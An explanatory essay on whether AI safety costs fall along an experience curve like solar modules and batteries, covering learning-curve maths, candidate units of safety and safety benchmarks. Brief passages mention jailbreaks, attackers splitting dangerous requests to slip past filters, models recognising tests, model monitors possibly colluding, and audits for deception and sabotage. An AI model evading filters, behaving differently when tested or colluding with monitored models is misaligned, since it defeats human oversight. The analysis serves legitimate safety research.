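# Does AI safety have a cost curve like those of solar power and batteries?

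## The question and the costs it concerns

Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* gives the price of solar panels, or modules, from 1975 to 2024 in inflation-adjusted dollars per watt. Two academic compilations supply the figures up to 2009, and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) supplies the rest from benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. The series leaves out installation costs, but its unit stays the same throughout, so prices can be compared across years. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that the price per watt fell from about $106 in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. That is a drop of roughly a fifth each time the world's cumulative capacity doubled, a pattern known as an experience curve. Prices have kept falling, and Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* cites IRENA for a drop of 75% since 2017.

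AI safety has no chart like this one. The term covers work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Developers and researchers can put a cost on particular protections, but they have no agreed price for safety as a whole, or even an agreed unit in which to state one. Costs could be falling without anyone recording them, but there is no reason to presume they are, because most technologies do not follow an experience curve. Our World in Data gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples of technologies that do not get cheaper at a steady rate as more are made.

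Whether AI safety has a cost curve depends on what the work produces, what that product costs and who bears the cost, whether the cost falls with time or use, and whether use causes the fall. A solar factory produces watts of capacity, while a safety team might count harmful requests blocked, models tested or accidents avoided, and these measures do not convert into one another. The cost may be borne by the developer, the customer whose reasonable request the system turns down, or both. Whether use causes the fall is the hardest question to settle. Firms that make more panels may learn to make them more cheaply, but customers may also buy more panels because the price dropped for some other reason, and the data usually look the same in both cases. A government deciding on a subsidy needs to know which it is, because early purchases lower prices for later buyers only if use brings the price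 down.

### How developers make and serve a large AI model

Safety work costs money at several points in a model's life. A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, instead of rules written by a programmer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to write, divides a model's development into six stages.

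Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model by running the data through the network and adjusting the weights until the network has captured the patterns in the data. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to act as an assistant. Post-training refines the base model through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. This stage needs less computation than pre-training but much more labour. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, and releases the resulting system to users. After release, the developer monitors and updates the system. Bengio and colleagues estimate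 that acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer pays for everything up to release once per model, however many people use it. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer a request, costs the developer money every time. It has also become a larger part of the bill, because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes computation.

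Spreading a one-time cost over more uses can create the appearance of a cost curve where there is none. If a safety test costs $1 million and the model goes on to give a billion answers, the test adds a tenth of a cent to each. If the model gives ten billion, the test adds a hundredth of a cent. The cost per answer halves each time the number of answers doubles, which is a much steeper fall than solar's. But the test still costs $1 million, nobody has learned to do it better, and the developer must pay again to test the next model.

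### Where the costs of safety work fall

Developers do some safety work while training the model. They can start by filtering the data, since a model that isn't trained on certain virology papers may be less able to help someone with dangerous biology. Filtering is expensive and makes mistakes, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. During post-training, the main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the highly rated ones. Most of the cost is labour. Developers also train models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. This requires examples of attacks that work, and attackers keep finding new ones, so developers have to pay part of the cost again each round. One crowd-sourced effort that Bengio and colleagues describe collected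 more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Besides costing money, training for safety can make a model less useful. For example, a method called unlearning suppresses a model's knowledge in a dangerous field, but it also takes away some legitimate uses of that knowledge. Researchers use the term alignment tax for the extra money and time an aligned AI system requires, and the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one.

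Other protections run alongside the model after release. The most common is a classifier, a smaller model that reads requests or answers and flags those that look harmful. Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning, its internal computations or a user's conduct over time. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks, and note that they need extra computation. If a developer checks every request, the total cost grows with use. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for reserving expensive treatment for the small share of tasks that could end in catastrophe. If developers apply a treatment that adds a hundred times the ordinary cost to only one action in a thousand, the total cost rises by about a tenth. The saving depends on reliably identifying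 the dangerous actions, which also costs money.

Testing comes mostly before release. Developers and outside evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things and run red-teaming exercises, which are authorised attempts to defeat its safeguards. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, puts the cost of thorough evaluation at millions of dollars a year. Reasoning models are part of the cause. They do better with more computation, so testers have to pay for more of it to find out the most a model can do. Testing has also become less dependable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers may have to spend more to learn the same amount.

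The cost of human review is wages rather than chips. People read the conversations that a classifier has flagged, or approve an automated system's actions before it carries them out. A chat service with millions of users cannot have a person check every answer, and people who do review tend to trust the machine more than they should. Cheaper chips won't lower this cost unless machines take over some of the reviewing. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs (2026)*, an AI researcher's blog post, reports that this has begun, and that developers can use models to monitor other models because models have so far shown little sign of scheming or colluding. If that holds, a labour cost becomes a computing cost, which could fall as computing gets cheaper. Model reviewers would be much less useful if models started to collude.

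Unlike the other safety costs, research spending isn't tied to a particular model. A laboratory that finds a better way to train a classifier pays for the research once and can use the result in every later model. If it publishes the result, competitors can use it too. Some lines of research have yet to produce such useful results. For example, methods that inspect a model's inner workings to verify its safety can give stronger assurance than ordinary tests, but Bengio and colleagues describe them as rarely competitive in practice. Research spending is also hard to express as a cost per unit, because its main product is a lower cost for the other kinds of safety work.

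### Cheaper, safer, and cheaper relative to capability

People who ask whether AI safety is "improving" may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether a given protection costs less than it used to. The second is whether AI does less harm or carries less risk. The third is whether developers can hold risk at a fixed level with a smaller share of their spending as models become more capable.

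The cost of a given protection can fall while the cost of keeping risk at the same level rises. In a hypothetical case, a firm runs a filter that adds 10 cents to every dollar it spends on running its model. A year later, an equally good filter adds 5 cents. In the meantime, the firm has released a model that can also help people break into computer networks, and it needs three more filters, at 5 cents each, to keep the risk where it was. The total is now 20 cents on the dollar, twice what it was. If the firm keeps to its budget of 10 cents, it can afford only one of the three new filters, and its product is more dangerous than the year before even though every filter has become cheaper.

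A developer can also make its system safer without any improvement in technique, by giving up more for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes this increase in the safety budget from an improvement in safety technology, which gives more safety for the same loss of usefulness. Only better technology would show up as a falling cost curve. A record of models behaving better is not enough to tell which of the two happened.

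Such a record exists for 2025. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, describes results from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Another model then scores the exchange. Misalignment scores fell sharply over the year while capabilities rose, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made progress. Rinehart credits competition, which he thinks gave companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. The results are good evidence that models behave better in tests, but they don't include costs. They are also weaker evidence about behaviour outside tests, because some models recognise when they are being tested.

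*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* starts from much the same observation as Rinehart but reaches a gloomier conclusion. It argues that models are becoming more aligned on several measures, including how well they keep to their developers' written specifications, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Its graphs show one person's intuitions and plot no data. Rinehart agrees that behaviour has improved and leaves open whether the improvement can keep pace with capability. They disagree only about how fast safety is improving relative to capability, which neither measures.

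The cost of safety also doesn't have to move in one direction as AI develops. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the safety spending needed to keep risk within a fixed tolerance changes over the course of AI development. It argues that this spending typically peaks somewhere in the middle, and that developers have to get past the peak. A cost that is rising now might therefore fall later, and one that looks low now might be low only because development is at an early stage.

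Clean energy has the same split. A book on solar's falling price, discussed by Inside Climate News, opens with the line "The climate problem is getting worse but the solutions are getting better." Solar panels got cheaper for decades while greenhouse gases kept accumulating.

The answers matter because costs affect what firms and governments are willing to do. A company that pays for an expensive safeguard can lose customers to one that skips it, and an article in Resources argues that without national rules, no AI company has an incentive to slow down. Governments at the UN climate conference of December 2023 called for tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 November* (2023). It is hard to imagine them doing so if solar modules still cost what they did in 1976, although cheap panels were surely not their only reason.

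## Experience curves in solar power and batteries

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published a study of what airplanes cost to build. He related the cost of a plane to the number built so far, and early studies in this line suggested that cost fell by about 20% each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubled. Researchers have since found experience curves for many other products, and they also call the pattern Wright's law. The usual formula is

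C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, C(x) is the cost of a unit at that point, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. When production doubles from x to 2x, cost changes by a factor of C(2x)/C(x) = 2^(−b). The x cancels out, so going from one unit to two cuts cost by the same fraction as going from one million to two million. That fraction is the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b).

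A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, cost falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level. But ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024, and each one requires as many new units as the whole industry had made before it. A young industry can double its cumulative production in a year or two, while an old one may need decades.

To work out how quickly a product gets cheaper, we therefore need to know its learning rate and how fast its production grows. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated both for 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). The table converts some of their estimates into yearly percentages.

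| Product | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Learning rate | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| Neoprene rubber | 1.5% | 63% | 2% |

Neoprene's learning rate of 63% appears better than that of transistors, but neoprene's cumulative production grew by only about a fifth over the 13 years of data. At that pace a doubling takes 46 years, so the 63% is extrapolated from a small part of one doubling. Records also rarely go back to the first unit, so researchers have to estimate how much producers had made before the data begin. For slow-growing products this estimate is large, which inflates the learning rate.

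### The record for solar modules and battery packs

The solar estimate of 23% is based on 41 years of data. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier review of solar studies that found an average of 20.2%, and attribute the variation in estimates to differences in data, period and method. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated that module prices had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. They report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013.

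Prices are now far lower. The price-reporting firm OPIS tracks a common type of Chinese module at the port of export, before shipping and import duties. Its benchmark was $0.106 per watt in mid-November 2026, down from $0.109 in late July, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). These are export prices in current dollars, so they don't exactly continue the older inflation-adjusted series.

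Solar module prices stopped falling for several years in the mid-2000s, during a shortage of polysilicon, the material from which most solar cells are made. Interruptions like this are compatible with a steady long-run trend. In the data that Lafond and colleagues use, the logarithm of the price changes by an average of −0.121 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.153. If the yearly changes follow a bell curve with those values, the price should rise in about one year out of five.

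The longest-running survey of battery prices comes from the research firm BloombergNEF, which began tracking them in 2010. McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* gives an average pack price of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of about 16% a year. The price was $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024, before reaching $108 in 2025 (Energy-Storage.news, *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*, 2025). Through 2025, prices had risen in only one year, 2022.

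Battery pack prices rose again in 2026. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports an average of $117 per kilowatt-hour in the latest survey, up 5% from the year before. The increase is measured from $111, not the $108 the firm published in 2025, presumably because it adjusted the older price for inflation. Packs still cost 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

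Prices varied widely around the average. Kothari gives $88 in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, where tariffs and local production raised prices by 16%. Prices rose by 23% for stationary storage packs and 2% for electric vehicle packs. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply chains, told Kothari that policy and shifts in supply and demand can move prices in the near term but typically don't change their path over five or ten years. She expects prices to start falling again, and the firm expects them to fall more gradually than before. One year of rising prices can't show whether she is right, because a temporary interruption and the start of a plateau would look the same at this stage.

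Both records also consist of prices, which can move even when production costs don't, for example when manufacturers cut their profit margins. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the previous year's drop partly to excess factory capacity and intense competition. The survey reports prices by year, so estimating a learning rate from it also requires data on how many kilowatt-hours of batteries the industry has produced.

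### Cost against output or cost against time

A simpler rule does without the second series. Gordon Moore, later the head of the chipmaker Intel, famously predicted regular doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a constant fraction each year:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−μt)

where t is time and μ is the rate of decline. Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production, whereas Moore's law ties it to the calendar. If the two laws gave different predictions for the past, we could look at the data and see which was right. Usually they don't, because production of most successful technologies has grown roughly exponentially.

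Suppose that cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, so that x = x₀ · e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

C = C₁ · (x₀ · e^(rt))^(−b) = (C₁ · x₀^(−b)) · e^(−brt)

The part in brackets is a constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate μ = b · r. This is Moore's law. The derivation also works backwards. Suppose that cost falls at the rate μ for reasons that have nothing to do with production, and that production happens to grow at the rate r. Then t = ln(x/x₀)/r, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

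C = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law with b = μ/r. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will find an experience curve that fits well, even though production had no effect on cost.

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate b at 0.380 and r at 0.318. The product of b and r is 0.121, which matches the yearly decline they measure directly. Uneven growth in production would help to distinguish the two laws, since only Wright's law predicts that cost responds to booms and slumps. But cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out most of the unevenness.

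Moore's law and Wright's law give different cost forecasts once growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment.

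Whether Wright's law describes a cause matters more for policy than for forecasting, because a subsidy can speed up the fall in price only if it does. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal relationship is not. Some researchers favour time as the explanation. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others, who measured experience by patent output and found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer, however, cite a study of the Second World War indicating that stimulating demand does lower prices. That study also found that Wright's law and a plain exponential trend over time predicted about equally well.

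### How well the curves predict

Researchers test these laws by hindcasting. They choose a past year, make a forecast using only the data up to that year, and compare it with what happened later. Nagy and colleagues tested several rival formulas this way in 2013, and Moore's and Wright's laws performed best, with roughly equal accuracy.

Farmer and Lafond then asked how large the errors should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes in cost and projected it forward. The data allowed 8,212 such forecasts, 6,391 of them for horizons of up to 20 years. Their model treats cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's cost is last year's cost plus the average trend plus a random shock, all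 in logarithms. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes behind the estimate. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates at long horizons when the record is short. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for some correlation between one year's shock and the next, the actual errors fitted the theory well across very different technologies.

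The margins of error are wide even for solar, which has one of the best-documented experience curves. Lafond and colleagues give a version of the formula for Wright's law. With their solar estimates, and with production growing at its historical rate, the middle forecast is that a module will cost 30% of its present price in ten years. The 95% range runs from about 9% to about 96% of the present price.

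Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose the technologies by looking at each one's whole record, which a forecaster in the middle of that record could not have done. Their results show how reliably a trend continues in technologies that turned out to improve. They are weaker evidence about AI safety, which is new and may or may not belong to that group.

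To test Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on 51 of these technologies. They gave the Wright forecasts the true figures for future production, a large advantage that no real forecaster has. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. In a 2008 test, Alberth had found the experience curve far better than a time trend. Lafond and colleagues' result is more convincing because they compared more forecasts and explained why the two laws should perform alike.

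Way and colleagues applied these methods to energy technologies in 2022. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, such forecasts have done well for renewables so far, with actual costs usually falling inside the 95% range. The large economic models that governments and the UN's climate panel rely on did much worse in the past, substantially overestimating the cost of renewables. J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all these studies except Alberth's, so those studies are not independent checks on one another.

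### Parts that get cheaper and parts that don't

The balance-of-system cost of a solar or wind plant is the cost of everything except the modules or turbines, including installation, wiring and permits. Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 data points on national costs, covering 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind, and tracked balance-of-system costs separately from module and turbine costs.

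Baumgärtner and Farmer found that solar module costs fell by about 12% a year, and that balance-of-system costs fell at about the same rate from 2000, when the data on them begin. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond had written that balance-of-system costs were falling more slowly than module costs. Balance-of-system costs differ a great deal between countries, but a country where they are unusually high or low tends to move back towards the world average over five to seven years. Baumgärtner and Farmer think that installers in one country are learning from those in others.

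Wind is different because turbine costs fell by about 4% a year from 1980, while average balance-of-system costs have not fallen in almost three decades of data. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest this is because bigger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to install.

If one part of a cost shrinks and the other stays the same, the total approaches a floor. Suppose a wind plant costs $100, half for the turbine and half for everything else. If the turbine's cost falls 4% a year, it halves in about 17 years, and the total falls to $75. After another 17 years the total is $62.50. It never drops below $50, and its yearly rate of decline shrinks towards zero even though the turbine's cost keeps falling 4% a year. Using their estimates of actual costs, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually settle near $35. Solar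 would then cost about a fifth as much as wind.

When Baumgärtner and Farmer repeated the analysis without the most recent years, the resulting forecasts were consistent with what followed. But they consider the global balance-of-system series too short to test the global forecasts meaningfully. The floor also depends on the flat trend continuing, and someone may still find a cheaper way to install large turbines.

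The arithmetic applies to any cost with several parts. For an AI safeguard that combines computation with human review, reviewers' wages could set a floor on the total cost. A curve fitted to early years in which computation made up most of that cost would not show the floor.

### What a curve requires

An experience curve requires a long series of costs. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from six years of data, but with so few years, the error from misjudging the trend soon exceeds the error from future shocks. In a forecast ten years ahead, the trend error is twice as large as the error from shocks, whereas with 40 yearly changes in the data it would be a quarter as large as the error from shocks.

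The curve also requires a measure of cumulative output. Solar has a good one, because the industry counts the watts it sells and made very little before the records begin. For other products, researchers have to reconstruct output in the early years, and the estimated learning rate can depend heavily on that reconstruction, as it does for neoprene. Without a measure of cumulative output, researchers can still plot cost against time, but they can't calculate a learning rate from the plot.

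Finally, the unit has to mean the same thing from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond call finding such units a ubiquitous problem in forecasting technological progress. They regard electricity as a favourable case, because a kilowatt-hour from one plant does the same work as a kilowatt-hour from another. Even so, the price per kilowatt-hour from coal and nuclear plants went up partly because the electricity had become cleaner and safer to produce. Television sets are a harder case, because they have improved so much that prices from different decades are for quite different products. Economists can adjust for quality, but this takes additional data, and Farmer and Lafond found the work prohibitive for a collection as large as theirs. Dropping every questionable series would have left them with little data.

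## What one unit of safety would be

A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. Any two accurate meters on the same wire show the same number of kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour heats as much water as any other, so a utility can divide its costs by the total number it supplies. Customers pay for kilowatt-hours, and the unit is the same amount of energy in 2026 as it was in 1980. The watt of solar capacity works similarly, because manufacturers test modules under a standard light at a standard temperature and sell them by the measured wattage.

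A unit of safety would need the same properties: it must be measurable, one unit must be much like another, units must add up, somebody must want them, and their meaning must not change. Researchers and developers have several candidates, but each lacks at least one of these properties. In general, the easier a candidate is to measure, the less it is related to harm.

### Exchanges screened and harmful answers prevented

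The simplest candidate is one exchange screened by a classifier, meaning a request and the model's answer to it. A developer's servers can log every screened exchange, so the counts are exact and can be added together. But the count doesn't reflect how well the classifier works. If a developer replaced a good classifier with one that never flags anything, at a tenth of the price, the cost per exchange would fall by 90%. Cost per exchange is therefore a useful measure only if the classifier's quality stays the same, which developers have to check by testing each new version on a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests.

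Exchanges also vary in size, from a single question to an afternoon of automated programming. Tokens, the words and pieces of words that models read and write, are a more consistent measure, and developers already charge by them. Neither count would reveal an attacker who splits a dangerous request into ten innocent-looking ones, because all ten would be logged as screened with no problems found.

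The number of harmful answers prevented is closer to what people care about, but measuring it requires an estimate of how many there would otherwise have been. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and stops 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, or about $1,010 per prevented answer. Its reputation then leads most attackers to give up, and the next year it stops 99 of 100. The cost per prevented answer rises to about $10,100, although the filter works as well as before and fewer people are trying to misuse the model. Harmful answers also vary widely in severity, but an insulting poem and instructions for making a nerve agent would each count as one.

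### Attacker hours and nines

Makers of safes have long had a unit for protection against a determined opponent. Testing laboratories attack a safe with tools and certify that it held out for 15 or 30 minutes. The equivalent for an AI model is the number of hours skilled testers need to get past its safeguards, which some red teams already record. This unit is linked to harm because many people who might misuse a model will give up if it takes long enough.

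But a burglar has to repeat the work on every safe, while a jailbreak is usually text that anyone can copy. If a team spends 200 hours finding a prompt that works and then posts it online, the next attacker needs only a few minutes, so the 200 hours measure only the first break-in. Attacker hours also don't reliably add up. Two safeguards that each take 20 hours to beat might take 40 hours together, or 20 if the same trick defeats both. The amount an attacker can do in an hour also changes over time, since one who has an AI system write and refine the prompts gets far more done than one who works by hand.

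Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and in general the number of nines is −log₁₀(p), where p is the failure rate. Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. The nines of two safeguards add up if their failures are independent, so two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests together miss 0.01%, but if both miss the same requests, they still miss 1%.

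Each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many tests to verify. If a system fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so n must be at least about 3/p. That is about 3,000 tests without a failure for three nines (99.9% reliability) and 3 million for six (99.9999%).

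The calculation assumes that failures occur at random, but attackers search for them. If a filter with four nines fails at random on one in 10,000 phrasings of a request, an attacker whose software tries 10,000 phrasings has a 63% chance of getting through.

A given number of nines also provides less protection as models take on more. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish 99% of ten-step tasks without a mistake, but only 37% of thousand-step tasks. Mistakes also become more serious, because a model that runs a company's computers can delete the company's records, while one that only writes text can give bad advice. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes current models as still far from the reliability and security that high-stakes uses require. All the candidate units have some version of this problem, because more capable models could do more harm.

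### Deaths averted and microdooms

Expected deaths averted would measure harm directly. Road safety agencies can use this unit because crashes are common enough that they can compare death rates with and without seat belts and see the difference within a few years. Some AI harms, such as bad medical advice, may also be frequent enough to measure this way, but the disasters that worry many safety researchers have not happened and may never happen.

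Suppose two analysts estimate the yearly chance that someone, with a model's help, starts a pandemic that kills 10 million people. One says 1 in 10,000, which gives 1,000 expected deaths a year. The other says 1 in a million, which gives 10. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves the chance would save a life for $10,000 on the first estimate and for $1 million on the second. Ten years without such a pandemic would be almost no evidence for either estimate, because the first implies a 99.9% chance of such a decade and the second a 99.999% chance.

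Some people who fund or study work on extreme risks use the microdoom as a unit of safety, meaning a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction. The name comes from the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which risk analysts use to compare activities such as skydiving and driving. Unlike micromorts, which are calculated from death statistics, microdooms depend on someone's forecast.

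If a $10 million measure removes a tenth of the risk, a funder who puts the risk at 10% would credit it with averting 10,000 microdooms, at $1,000 each. A funder who puts the risk at 0.1% would credit it with averting 100, at $100,000 each. If the second funder adopted the first one's forecast, the cost per microdoom would fall by 99%, which would look like major progress on a chart even though neither the measure nor its price had changed.

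Microdooms from separate measures also don't simply add up. Suppose two measures each halve a 10% risk. Either one alone is worth 50,000 microdooms. Together they cut the risk to 2.5%, which is worth 75,000, so whichever comes second is worth only 25,000 and costs twice as much per microdoom as it would have alone. Cost per microdoom can therefore rise as safety work accumulates, even if nobody gets worse at it.

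### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmark scores avoid some of these problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so different people can run it and get roughly the same result. But a higher score may show only that a model is more capable, not that it is safer.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability across 26 chat models. To get a capability score, they applied principal component analysis to the models' results on 12 general benchmarks, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then correlated each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the capability ranking, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% would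 mean identical rankings, and −100% would mean opposite rankings. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
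| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model writes | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety. GPQA is in the table because researchers have used it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but it is a hard science exam that other researchers use as a standard measure of capability. If GPQA points counted as units of safety, the cost of safety would fall exactly as fast as the cost of answering science questions.

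A property can still be valuable when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better whatever the reason. But the score will then rise as developers build larger models, with or without any safety work, so a researcher can't tell what the safety work cost or achieved. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

Sometimes the scoring formula alone decides the result. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because its formula also rewards right answers. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

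In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in newer benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on the safe records and its accuracy on the unsafe ones had a rank correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge's headline score is also easy to game. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 real models, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

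Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three of the benchmarks and got three different rankings. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, in which an agent receives harmful multi-step tasks, and last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that bungles the task can score as well as one that refuses. Points on one benchmark can't be converted into points on another. Correlations based on so few models are also unreliable. In an early sample of seven, good scores on AgentHarm went with bad scores at recognising safe records (−0.64), but the relationship disappeared with all 18 models (+0.02). Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 deserves some of the same caution.

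Other work suggests that safety and capability overlap only partly. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers over long tasks, reports that more capable models generally act more safely but can still commit to unsafe steps and rely on unchecked assumptions. Its scores exclude runs in which the agent failed to complete the task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability more than growth in capability would predict, so at least some scores respond to safety work.

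Benchmark scores were more closely correlated when Wang and colleagues compared tests of the same behaviour. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test, though the margin of error was wide. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. A unit for that one behaviour is more plausible than one for safety as a whole.

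### The price of capability

Researchers have come closer to a unit for capability. They pick a score on a fixed test and track the lowest cost of reaching it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that this cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) repeats one of the examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on the hardest version of GPQA at about $0.30 a question, and by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna could match it for $0.0004. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) puts the pace at 18 times that of lithium batteries, apparently comparing exponential rates.

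The number is best treated as approximate. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the measurements start in 2023, that the earlier part of the curve is extrapolated, and that the headline comparison uses only GPQA. The decline also slowed from 66% a quarter to 32% after two years, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Roodman's institute, Epoch AI, acknowledges another weakness, which is that developers may tune their models for particular tests.

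The price of a token is easier to look up than the cost of a test score, but the two can move differently. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined old price lists with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year on the science and mathematics tests. On the software engineering test, there was too little data to rule out that the price hadn't fallen. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored highest rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many, the better answer costs ten times as much.

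Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. The capability-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%, because new models kept surpassing earlier ones at similar prices. Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task fell or rose. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so they do not test Roodman's estimate.

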